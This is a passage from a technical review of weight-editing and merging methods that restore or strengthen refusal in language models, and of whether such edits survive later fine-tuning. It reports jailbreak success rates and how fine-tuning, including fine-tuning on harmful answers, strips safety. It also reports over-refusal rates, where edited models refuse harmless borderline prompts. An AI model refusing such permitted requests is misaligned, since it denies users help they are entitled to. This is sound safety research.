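Developers fine-tuned the Dolphin chat models to ignore safety restrictions. Abu Shairah and colleagues expected the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts to fail on these models, because a model that seldom refuses gives little refusal signal to extract. They therefore added a system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) to both sets of prompts, telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They computed the direction from these prompts, edited the weights, and tested the model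 without the system prompt.

| Dolphin 3.0 model | Refusal before the edit | Direction computed with the safety prompt | Direction computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

With the safety prompt, the edit raised refusal in all four models, and compliance with ordinary requests stayed above 99%. Without the prompt, three of the four were less likely to refuse than before the edit. The smallest model also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 35.3% to 30.1%.

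The activations help explain this. In the Qwen-based Dolphin model, harmful and harmless prompts produced activations that overlapped heavily without the safety prompt and formed clearer clusters with it. Suppose one coordinate represents a request's subject and another represents refusal. In an aligned model, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones might be $(1, 4)$, which is mostly refusal. In a model trained to comply with harmful requests, the difference might be $(1, -0.5)$, which is mostly subject matter and points slightly away from refusal, so strengthening it would make refusal less likely.

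*ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering activations, computes its steering direction from harmful prompts alone. It subtracts the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts the model refuses, which removes much of the signal from the harmful subject matter. The method needs a model that already refuses some requests.

The harm from omitting the safety prompt is less clear in other tests. The edit without that prompt made the Qwen-based model refuse fewer direct requests, but it lowered the attack success rate on every jailbreak set, for example from 96.7% to 82.8% on WildJailbreak. Different classifiers judged the direct requests and the jailbreaks, which may explain some of the conflict. In the Llama3.1-8B model, the direction computed without the safety prompt did slightly better on every jailbreak set except WildJailbreak.

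A model that refuses every direct harmful request can still be unsafe. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the Llama3.1-8B Dolphin model as fully realigned because it refused 100% of direct requests, but 82.8% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it, compared with 1.8% against the edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For three of the Dolphin models, the study also includes an aligned model of the same family and size. In all three pairs, the edit raised the refusal rate by more percentage points in the Dolphin model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was 36.0 points in the Dolphin model and 9.8 in the aligned one. But the edit multiplied the odds of refusal by about 6 in that Dolphin model and about 31 in its aligned counterpart, and the Dolphin model still refused fewer requests after the edit (86.0% against 99.6%). Which model benefited more therefore depends on the measure. The comparison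 is also imperfect because the researchers used the safety prompt only for the Dolphin models.

These results suggest that ROSI can produce quite different edits on different checkpoints. It recomputes $\hat{s}$ from each model's current activations and $\bar{w}$ from its current weights, so training that weakens refusal can also make it harder to find the direction needed to restore refusal. A base model might have the same problem, and a safety prompt might help only if the model can follow it. Whether ROSI was applied before or after ordinary fine-tuning also made a large difference.

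### Over-refusal on borderline prompts

Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal because few of them resemble a harmful request. Borderline prompts, which are harmless but mention dangerous subjects or use alarming words, are a harder test.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used such prompts to test a different edit. They looked for attention heads that respond to the harmful word in a request, and for heads and neurons whose outputs point along a refusal direction. They then doubled the output weights of the selected heads and, in some models, multiplied the selected neurons' output weights by 1.5. To test safety, they generated new attacks against each edited model, which is a harder test than reusing attacks designed for the original.

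| Model | Safe answers under attack | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

Over-refusal rose in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues call these increases modest, but Mistral's rate rose by more than half. Over-refusal fell in Llama-2, which they interpret as a sign of sharper judgement. The fall could also reflect worse writing, since they counted refusals by keyword and the edit raised Llama-2's perplexity from 11.62 to 18.35. Guanaco, which had refused the fewest direct requests before the edit, improved least in safety. That would be expected if the edit strengthens existing refusal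 mechanisms, but it is only one model.

Sun and colleagues found a better trade-off between refusal under attack and over-refusal on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their edit raised the refusal rate under attack from 49.9% to 88.1% and over-refusal on borderline prompts from 60.1% to 66.4%. Run-time steering that caused about the same over-refusal (65.8%) reached a refusal rate of only 60.5% under attack. However, the edit also lowered average accuracy on mathematics, code and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-weight version, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7% as safety rose from 66.6% to 97.0%. A vision-language model based on Qwen2.5 lost almost no accuracy. Sun and colleagues chose their settings by ranking them on the target behaviour, which favours strong edits. Their paper shares two authors with that of Chu and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

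ROSI has no published results on borderline prompts, but steering experiments suggest that it could reduce compliance with harmless ones. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard refusal vector lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with harmless borderline prompts also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. ROSI reduced the same model's compliance by only one point, but that was measured on ordinary instructions. *OPIUM*'s own method, which adjusts the steering to protect harmless requests, raised full compliance to 61.3% but lowered attack success only to 27.5%.

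Choosing a better direction may not prevent over-refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. Many of the directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering three chat models along any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together, in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. These experiments added a constant vector at run time. The effect of a weight edit depends on the input, so an edit could in principle be more selective.

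Safety training can cause over-refusal too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with two safety-trained versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of harmless test prompts, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

Few studies have tested safety edits computed directly from a reasoning model's activations. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) trains a LoRA update instead, and *Self-Guard* (2026) adds a safety vector at run time. Sun and colleagues edited the weights of two reasoning models, but to shorten their reasoning.

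### Adding a second intervention

Strengthening more of the components involved in refusal does not always make a model safer. Chu and colleagues tested each part of their edit separately and in combination. In Llama-3-8B, doubling both kinds of attention head raised the rate of safe answers under their strongest attack from 14% to 89%. Strengthening the neurons as well lowered that rate to 27%, and lowered the rate on direct harmful requests from 100% to 91%. In Llama-2-7B, strengthening the neurons as well raised the rate under the strongest attack from 92% to 99%.

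An edit and a system prompt seem to combine more predictably. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited five instruction-tuned models to stop them from following instructions to write sexist answers. They compared each model's activations when a prompt asked for a sexist answer and when it asked for a fair one. They gave higher scores to large weights whose inputs were more active under the sexist instruction, then rescaled the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. On average, the share of sexist answers fell from 57.9% to 24.3% with the edit alone, to 30.2% with only a system prompt asking for fairness, and to 11.9% with both.

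In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowered the share from 84.5% to 32.8%, and the system prompt lowered it to 37.9%. Using both lowered it to 5.2%, which matches the prediction from adding the two effects in log-odds. In Falcon3-3B, the same calculation predicts 7.7%, but the measured share was 14.7%, a difference of about eight answers on the 116-item test.

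## Repairing safety after fine-tuning has weakened it

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that both ordinary instruction data, such as Alpaca, and deliberately harmful examples had this effect. Researchers have since tried to repair these models by adding a safety vector to the weights or by merging the model with a safer one. Many of these repairs remove most of the damage, but few studies compare them on equal terms with the obvious alternative of including refusals in the training data.

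### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning still weakens safety in recent models, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on four tasks, such as sorting news articles and answering yes-or-no questions. Attack success on three sets of harmful prompts rose by 7.7 percentage points on average. Training on news articles raised it from 41% to 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 36.7% to 38.3% for Llama-3-8B. Training Llama-3-8B on yes-or-no questions lowered it to 34.1%. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Fraser and colleagues that fine-tuning can make safety evaluations less stable, so small changes may not mean much.

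Bhardwaj and colleagues found greater damage when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on school mathematics. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions in CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. After LoRA training, the average was 33.6%, ranging from 21.2% for Hindi to 46.4% for code. After full fine-tuning, the average was 22.2%. LoRA did more damage even though it trains far fewer weights, but this may be due to the training settings as much as the method.

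### RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their repair RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". Its safety vector $v$ is the original chat model minus a copy trained on harmful answers, in this case to 100 questions. They made one vector for LoRA models and another for fully fine-tuned models, and used the same strength for every task:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + 0.5\,v$$

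They reason that fine-tuning makes a useful change to the weights and also moves them by $-\lambda v$, away from safety. Adding $\gamma v$ leaves $(\gamma - \lambda)v$, so the repair is exact when $\gamma = \lambda$. However, any update can be written this way, for any $v$ and $\lambda$, by counting the remainder as the useful change. The movement along $-v$ is therefore an assumption, and only experiments can show whether adding $v$ helps.

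One version of RESTA also uses DARE (drop and rescale), which sets a random 30% of the entries in the fine-tuning update to zero and divides the rest by 0.7 to keep the expected update the same. The table gives the share of harmful answers with this version, averaged over the five fine-tuned models.

| Test set | Original chat model | After LoRA | LoRA, repaired | After full fine-tuning | Full, repaired |
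|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 12.2% | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 3.7% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The CatQA results are weaker evidence because the 100 questions used to create the safety vector came from that set. On the other three sets, the repair lowered the average from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA. For full fine-tuning, the published average fell from 9.2% to 1.5%. Averaging the individual models' scores instead gives 10.9% and 2.3%, partly because some of the published averages do not match the scores they summarize. The published 1.5% also seems to use whichever version, with or without DARE, did better on each test set.

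Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA without DARE reduced task performance by 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. These are relative losses, equivalent to about 0.8 and 0.1 percentage points. With DARE, which gave the 5.1% harmfulness figure, the loss after LoRA was 1.1 points. LoRA training had improved task scores by 4.1 points on average, so RESTA with DARE removed about a quarter of that gain.

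The repair partly carried over to other languages. For the LoRA models trained on Chinese and English instructions, RESTA without DARE recovered 63% of the lost safety on the English version of CatQA, 60% on the Vietnamese version and 44% on the Chinese version. The repaired models still gave harmful answers to 27.4% of the Vietnamese questions, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

### Removing the harmful side effects of a safety vector

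A safety vector contains everything that changed during the harmful fine-tune, including changes that have nothing to do with refusal. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to keep only the part that matters for safety. They build the vector from 500 harmful questions with harmful answers. Then they run 128 harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model, record the outputs of each weight matrix, and find the main directions of those outputs by singular value decomposition. If the columns of $U$ are the directions they keep, the repair is approximately

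$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\, U U^\top V$$

where $V$ is the part of the safety vector that belongs to this matrix. The full method also gives more weight to the leading directions.

The method uses an entropy measure to choose the number of directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' squared size along direction $i$, the method keeps the fewest leading directions whose terms $-p_i \log p_i$ add up to more than a chosen fraction of the total. For example, if the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the leading direction contains 70% of the squared size but only 31% of the entropy, so a threshold of 70% requires two directions. This rule can keep so many directions that the term "low-rank" fits only loosely in some layers. At a threshold of 90%, the retained proportions for two matrices in the same layer of Llama 3.1 differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least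 one of them kept more than 30% of its possible directions.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the Llama results for two tasks: sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics after LoRA fine-tuning, and answering medical questions in Chinese after full fine-tuning. BLEU measures how closely an answer matches a reference text. Lisa alternates between training on the task and on safety data, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous weights.

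| Method | Yahoo accuracy | CatQA refusals after Yahoo training | Medical BLEU | CatQA refusals after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63% | 12% | 0.44 | 12% |
| 500 safe examples mixed in | 64% | 15% | 0.42 | 34% |
| Lisa | 45% | 89% | 0.21 | 98% |
| RESTA | 25% | 62% | 0.18 | 97% |
| LSSF | 64% | 99% | 0.42 | 99% |

LSSF restored refusal with almost no loss of performance on either task, whereas RESTA seriously reduced performance on both. The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. The fine-tuning data also appears to have included 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the same dataset that supplied the safety vector, so the repair may have worked well partly because it reversed a very similar kind of training.

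A separate experiment gives better evidence for the filtering. Further safety training on jailbreak prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. When Zhou and colleagues added only the filtered part of the weight change from this training to the original model, it still refused 98% and scored 81.9% on IFEval. They conclude that safety occupies its own low-rank subspace, but experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues call this into question. A control with random subspaces of the same size would have helped to test this claim, because discarding any large part of the weight change might also have protected the IFEval score.

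EnchTable, the tangent-space method of Wu and colleagues, scales the safety vector instead of filtering it. It first sets the vector's length to a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the fine-tuning update's length, with $\beta = 0.1$ by default. It then multiplies the part of the vector in layer $i$ by $e^{-s_i}$, where $s_i$ is larger when the leading directions of the safety vector and the fine-tuning update overlap more. At $s_i = 1$, for example, the layer gets 37% of the amount it would get with no overlap penalty.

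RESTA lowered the mathematics model's score from 59.7% to 44.3%, while EnchTable left it almost unchanged at 59.9%. RESTA lowered the medical model's score from 73.7% to 61.7%, and EnchTable lowered it to 73.6%. Wu and colleagues also repaired three models for writing code. The table gives their unsafe rates, with code scores in brackets.

| Model | Before repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
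| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.4% (68.3%) | 5.6% (66.2%) | 5.4% (72.6%) |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 64.8% (40.6%) | 64.5% (40.6%) | 15.0% (43.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA | 27.3% (60.1%) | 27.6% (60.1%) | 5.1% (59.5%) |

RESTA changed neither the safety nor the code score of the last two models, which suggests that its vector was too small for them rather than wrongly directed. Strength also seems to explain part of EnchTable's success. When Wu and colleagues trained the vector in the tangent space but skipped the scaling, the unsafe rate of their Llama 3 code model stayed at about 80% and its code score did not change. With scaling but an ordinary safety vector, the unsafe rate was 63.7% and the code score fell from 67.4% to 57.7%. With both scaling and the tangent-space vector, the unsafe rate was 2.9% and the code score was 63.2%. The unsafe rate was lowest at a strength of about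 $\beta = 0.12$ and rose beyond that.

### Repairs for models that change often

SafeGene trains one safety adapter for a model family and reuses it for different tasks, so a company that retrains its model every month does not have to design a new repair each time. Wang and colleagues take an aligned model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened, and train a LoRA adapter that makes the weakened copy imitate the aligned one. They keep the adapter only in layers whose activations are larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. To repair a fine-tuned model, they freeze the adapter and train only its strength in each layer, a single number, on a few examples from the new task setting.

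The repair lowered attack success rates by 11.5 points on average and hardly changed task accuracy. For the Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on news articles, attack success fell from 60% to 34%. For the corresponding Llama-3-8B model, it fell only from 38.3% to 34.6%, but fine-tuning had done little damage to that model's safety. These rates are much higher than those that Bhardwaj and colleagues report, even for the original aligned models, but the two studies used different judges and mostly different prompts.

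People who download a LoRA adapter from a public website usually don't have its training data or the time to retrain it. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) address this case with neural weight translation. They train pairs of adapters on the same subject, one with safety examples in the data and one without. They then train a neural network to turn the unsafe adapter's weights into those of the safe one. The trained network can translate a new adapter in a single pass, with no further training. It combines a cautious translator with a more aggressive one, and a router sets how much of each to use for every weight matrix.

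The repair lowered the adapters' average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and they kept 88% of their specialist knowledge by the researchers' measure. The experiments covered eight professional subjects and models from four families, with up to 72 billion weights. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public website. Each base model needs its own translator because its network depends on the shapes of the model's weight matrices.

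Arazzi and colleagues start from pretrained base models that never learned to refuse, so the translation has to supply the refusal that better training would have given the adapter, rather than restore refusal that was lost. This is harder than reversing a recent fine-tune of an aligned model, so the remaining 13% is difficult to compare with RESTA's 5.1%.

### Merging with an aligned model

Farn and colleagues proposed an even simpler repair in 2024, which is to average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. If fine-tuning changed the aligned weights $\theta$ by $b$, and the aligned model gets a share $w$ of the average, the result is

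$$(1-w)(\theta + b) + w\,\theta = \theta + (1-w)\,b$$

Merging therefore shrinks the fine-tuning update without changing its direction. This can reduce the loss of safety by a larger fraction than the task gain. Springer and colleagues' second-order estimate implies that, for an idealised aligned starting model, the loss of safety grows with the square of the update, so merging multiplies it by $(1-w)^2$. Merging multiplies a task gain that is proportional to the update by $(1-w)$. With $w = 0.3$, the merged model would keep 70% of the gain and 49% of the damage. It would keep even more of the gain if the last part of the fine-tuning added little to task performance. The estimate is less reliable for large updates or when the starting model was far from perfectly aligned.

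Thakkar and colleagues developed MergeAlign, which combines a specialist model with a separate aligned model built on the same base. With equal weights, the merged model is the base plus half of the specialist's task vector and half of the aligned model's. They tested it on medical and financial versions of Llama 3 and reported large improvements in safety with little or no loss of specialist knowledge. Unlike the method of Farn and colleagues, MergeAlign doesn't require the specialist to have been aligned, but averaging weakens both task vectors.

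General-purpose merging methods have given much less consistent results. Wu and colleagues tested several, including TIES, which resolves sign conflicts between two updates, and Model Stock, which sets the merging weights based on the models' geometry. On their Llama 3 code model, Model Stock lowered the unsafe rate from 80.2% to 5.4%, but the code score fell from 67.4% to 55.5%. On the mathematics model, it raised the unsafe rate from 47.1% to 59.9% and cut the mathematics score from 59.7% to 2.6%. TIES made all three Llama 3 models less safe, but it lowered the Mistral model's unsafe rate from 64.8% to 9.4% while reducing its code score by 7.3 points.

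### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger took a different approach to removing side effects in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which appeared in 2025. They fine-tune two copies of a model, one on examples of the desired behaviour and one on examples of its opposite, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$v = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

Changes that both fine-tunes make cancel out. Suppose one coordinate of the weights controls answer length and another controls refusal, and both training sets contain short answers. Training on refusals changes the weights by $(2, 1)$, and training on compliant answers changes them by $(2, -1)$. The contrastive vector is the difference, $(0, 2)$, which affects only refusal. RESTA uses only the harmful fine-tune (the one on compliant answers) and negates its change, so its vector would be $(-2, 1)$, which also makes answers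 longer.

Fierro and Roger tried this on a model they had trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, none of which called for a refusal. They then tested it on GSMDanger, a set of harmful requests worded like school mathematics problems. This test is demanding because its prompts resemble those the model has just learned always to answer. Adding the vector partly restored the model's refusals and preserved the improvement in mathematics. But mixing some refusals into the GSM8K training data also gave strong results, so anyone who still controls the training run may not need the edit.

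### When a vector from one checkpoint fits another

All of these methods apply a weight change computed on one model to another model, which may not work even when the weights have the same shapes. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the source of the safety vector. They computed one vector from Llama 3's base model and another from its Instruct version, and added each to the same code model. The unsafe rate was 72.7% with the base vector and 2.9% with the Instruct vector. The code score was slightly higher with the base vector (65.3% against 63.2%), so the model still worked with that vector but had not been made safe.

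This is probably because a base model has little refusal behaviour for harmful fine-tuning to remove, so its vector mostly reflects other effects of the harmful examples. A developer with only a base model could still compute a vector by training the model on refusals, but this different procedure needs separate testing.

The model that receives the vector doesn't need the same training history. The code and mathematics models that Wu and colleagues repaired are described as built on Llama-3-8B, which may mean the base model rather than the Instruct version. If so, the vector gave them safety training they had never had. It still worked, probably because all these models descend from the same pretrained weights.

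*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), a distillation study of Qwen3 and other models, measures the similarity of such changes more directly by comparing the weight change from distilling a base model with the change from distilling a post-trained version of it. The cosine similarity was 0.73 for two post-trained models but only 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a cosine of 0.73, one vector, scaled to fit the other as closely as possible, accounts for 53% of the other's squared length; at 0.30, it accounts for 9%. The overlap between a base model's changes and a tuned model's changes can therefore vary widely from one model to another. However, these changes come from making a model smaller, not from safety training, so they don't measure how well a safety vector would transfer.

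Arazzi and colleagues compared safety changes across subjects, and their finding seems to conflict with RESTA. For each subject, they subtracted the weights of the unsafe adapter from those of its safe counterpart. The resulting corrections were nearly perpendicular to one another, so they argue that no fixed vector can repair every adapter. Yet RESTA's single safety vector improved all five LoRA models that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested.

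The starting models may explain the difference. The RESTA models all came from one aligned checkpoint and needed to recover the same refusal behaviour, whereas the adapters of Arazzi and colleagues each had to learn refusal from scratch. Different training runs can also reach similar behaviour through very different weights, so a vector can make a model refuse even if it points in a different direction from the change that safety training would have made. Researchers need to add the vector and test the model to find out whether it works.

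### Is a repair better than more safety training?

| Repair | Data used to build it | Safety training used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | None | No comparison |
| LSSF | 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, 128 with refusals | 500 safe examples in the fine-tuning data | 99% of CatQA questions refused with LSSF, 15% with safe examples (Llama 3.1, Yahoo task) |
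| EnchTable | 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | DPO on 20,000 preference pairs after fine-tuning | 4.6% unsafe with EnchTable, 25.6% with full DPO, 52.6% with LoRA DPO |
| Neural weight translation | Pairs of safe and unsafe adapters | Safety examples in the fine-tuning data | 13% attack success after translation, 1.4% with safety examples |

None of these comparisons uses the same data for both methods. EnchTable easily beat DPO and took about 400 seconds, compared with 18,000 for full DPO. But Wu and colleagues ran DPO on a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, much of which has little to do with refusing the test questions. EnchTable's vector comes from Llama 3 Instruct, so it also benefits from the safety training Meta gave that model.

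Zhou and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches with equal amounts of data, and they found that the repair worked far better than mixing safety data into the training. However, their 500 safe examples made up only about 1% of the training set, which also seems to have contained 500 harmful ones. Arazzi and colleagues found that mixing in safety data worked far better than the repair. They use the results of mixing as the target for their method, since people who download adapters cannot mix in safety data themselves.

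A fairer test would use the same harmful questions for both repairs. Researchers could build a safety vector from harmful answers to those questions and retrain the damaged model on refusals. The original aligned model can write the refusals, as it did for LSSF's calibration data, so retraining would need no human labelling. Both repairs should get the same computing time for choosing their settings. If the retrained model were as safe and as good at its task as the one repaired with the vector, the vector's main advantage would be that developers can reuse it.

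### Does the repaired model behave like the original?

A repaired model can have a similar safety score to the original aligned model and still behave differently. Attack success rates for the models that Wang and colleagues repaired averaged about 3.8 points below those of the original aligned models. A medical model repaired with EnchTable had an unsafe rate of 0.9%, compared with 3.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In these cases the repair did more than undo the fine-tuning, either because the vector was stronger than necessary or because it strengthened refusal in a new way.

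Repair also reduced unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts. Wu and colleagues tested prompts that misrepresent the purpose of a harmful request. The fine-tuned code and mathematics models gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time and Llama 3 Instruct about 60% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for the repaired models. In a test on a Japanese reasoning model, the unsafe rate fell from 62.8% to 12.0%, below the 28.5% rate of the model it was built from.

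A repaired model that is safer than the original may refuse too much. The evaluations of RESTA, LSSF and EnchTable did not include borderline prompts, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, and their task benchmarks are too easy a test of over-refusal.

Researchers could check this by giving the original, fine-tuned and repaired models the same prompts and comparing their answers one by one. Suppose the original and repaired models each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. They might both fail on the same five requests, or each might fail on a different five. In the second case, the repair has created new weaknesses that can't be seen in the average refusal rate. The same comparison on borderline harmless prompts would show whether the repaired model refuses questions that the original answered.

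## Whether an edit survives later fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model's weights can't repair every copy that users later fine-tune. An edit made before release could make those repairs unnecessary, but only if it survives the users' fine-tuning. Much of the evidence on survival comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts rather than how a model handles harmful requests.

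### Factual edits after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new facts into each model, fine-tuned it on an unrelated task and tested the facts again. They compared three editing methods. MEMIT computes a change to the MLP matrices of a few layers. AlphaEdit also changes a few layers, but only along directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. MEND trains a small auxiliary network that turns an example of the new fact into a weight change.

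The researchers tested three base models, GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B, and one instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives the share of 1,000 edits from the zsRE test set that were successful before and after training on commonsense questions. On zsRE, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

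| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

LoRA reduced the success rate in all six cases. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama 2. Across all zsRE tests of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by an average of 38%, compared with 29% for LoRA and 30% for DoRA. The small gap between LoRA and DoRA means little, because the figures for the two methods are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

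Edits usually decayed more when there were more of them. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, GPT-J's success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0% after LoRA fine-tuning. The paper's headline figure for this case is that 25.27% of the successful edits failed, but the drop in success rate implies at least 44% if both figures count whole edits. The training data also mattered. With 100 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's success rate was 89.9% after training on commonsense questions and 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts.

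Fine-tuning reduced edit success by a similar proportion in the instruction-tuned model and the base models. After 1,000 MEND edits, fine-tuning with DoRA lowered the edit success rate from 71.2% to 53.0% in Llama 2 and from 82.2% to 63.4% in Llama 3.1 Instruct, relative losses of 25% and 23%. The two models belong to different generations, so this is only a rough comparison of base and tuned checkpoints.

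When fine-tuning removed an edit, the model did not always return to its old answer. One edit had changed a model's answer about where a man worked from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In the examples the researchers read by hand, edits towards common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to survive, and those towards rare names tended to disappear. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, perhaps because training had erased other edits that conflicted with them.

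### Tuning some layers and freezing others

Cheng and colleagues expected that fine-tuning only the edited layers would remove edits and that fine-tuning only the other layers would preserve them. They tested this on Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and CounterFact, an easier test set. An edit counts as successful on CounterFact if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which the unedited model already did for 20% of the facts.

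| Layers fine-tuned | 100 edits: still working | 100 edits: task score | 1,000 edits: still working | 1,000 edits: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.2 | 100.0% | 4.8 |
| All | 98.0% | 81.7 | 90.6% | 81.0 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 65.4 | 57.8% | 65.4 |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 80.6 | 60.3% | 72.5 |

On these figures, fine-tuning only the edited layers removed far more edits than fine-tuning all layers. The researchers attribute this to training changing each layer more when it can change fewer layers.

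However, the figures for fine-tuning all layers may belong to another model, because they match the paper's main results for GPT2-XL after DoRA. For Llama 2, the main results are 61% and 56.9% after DoRA, and 66% and 52.4% after LoRA. If those are the right figures, fine-tuning every layer removed about as many edits as fine-tuning only the edited layers.

The result for the other layers doesn't depend on this comparison. Freezing the edited layers failed to protect the edits, even though training could not put anything back into those matrices ($P\Delta$ is zero there). An edit can stop working while its own weights stay the same, because other layers can change the inputs that reach the edited matrix or counteract its output.

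AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's in many of the tests. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can freely overwrite the unused directions in which AlphaEdit stores its edits. But the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an output error and an input, so inputs with no component along a direction produce no gradient there, and training on them should leave those weights nearly unchanged. A shift in the inputs from earlier layers is a more likely cause, though the researchers did not test for one.

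A comparison of activations before and after each step showed that fine-tuning shifted them more than editing did, and across more layers. Edits that later disappeared had caused smaller shifts than edits that survived, which suggests that stronger edits last longer.

### How far this applies to refusal

Safety edits probably don't decay at the same rate as factual edits. Fine-tuning on commonsense questions has no direct bearing on a false belief about an actress's mother tongue. Ordinary instruction data, however, consists almost entirely of requests that the model should answer, so training on it may push directly against refusal, which would make a safety edit decay faster than a factual one.

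Other differences should help the safety edit survive fine-tuning. A factual edit must respond to one subject, so a small shift in the inputs can disable it. ROSI has more redundancy because it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream and affects many kinds of request. A factual edit also contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, whereas an edit that strengthens refusal in an aligned model reinforces existing behaviour. Refusals tend to begin with common words, and factual edits lasted longest when their target was a common word.

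In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that edits to image-generation models also generally weakened after fine-tuning. To preserve edits, they recommend fine-tuning with LoRA or with DreamBooth, which trains on a few pictures of one subject. But for edits that reduce gender stereotypes, LoRA changed the results as much as full fine-tuning on average, and only DreamBooth did better.

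### Exaggerating alignment before fine-tuning

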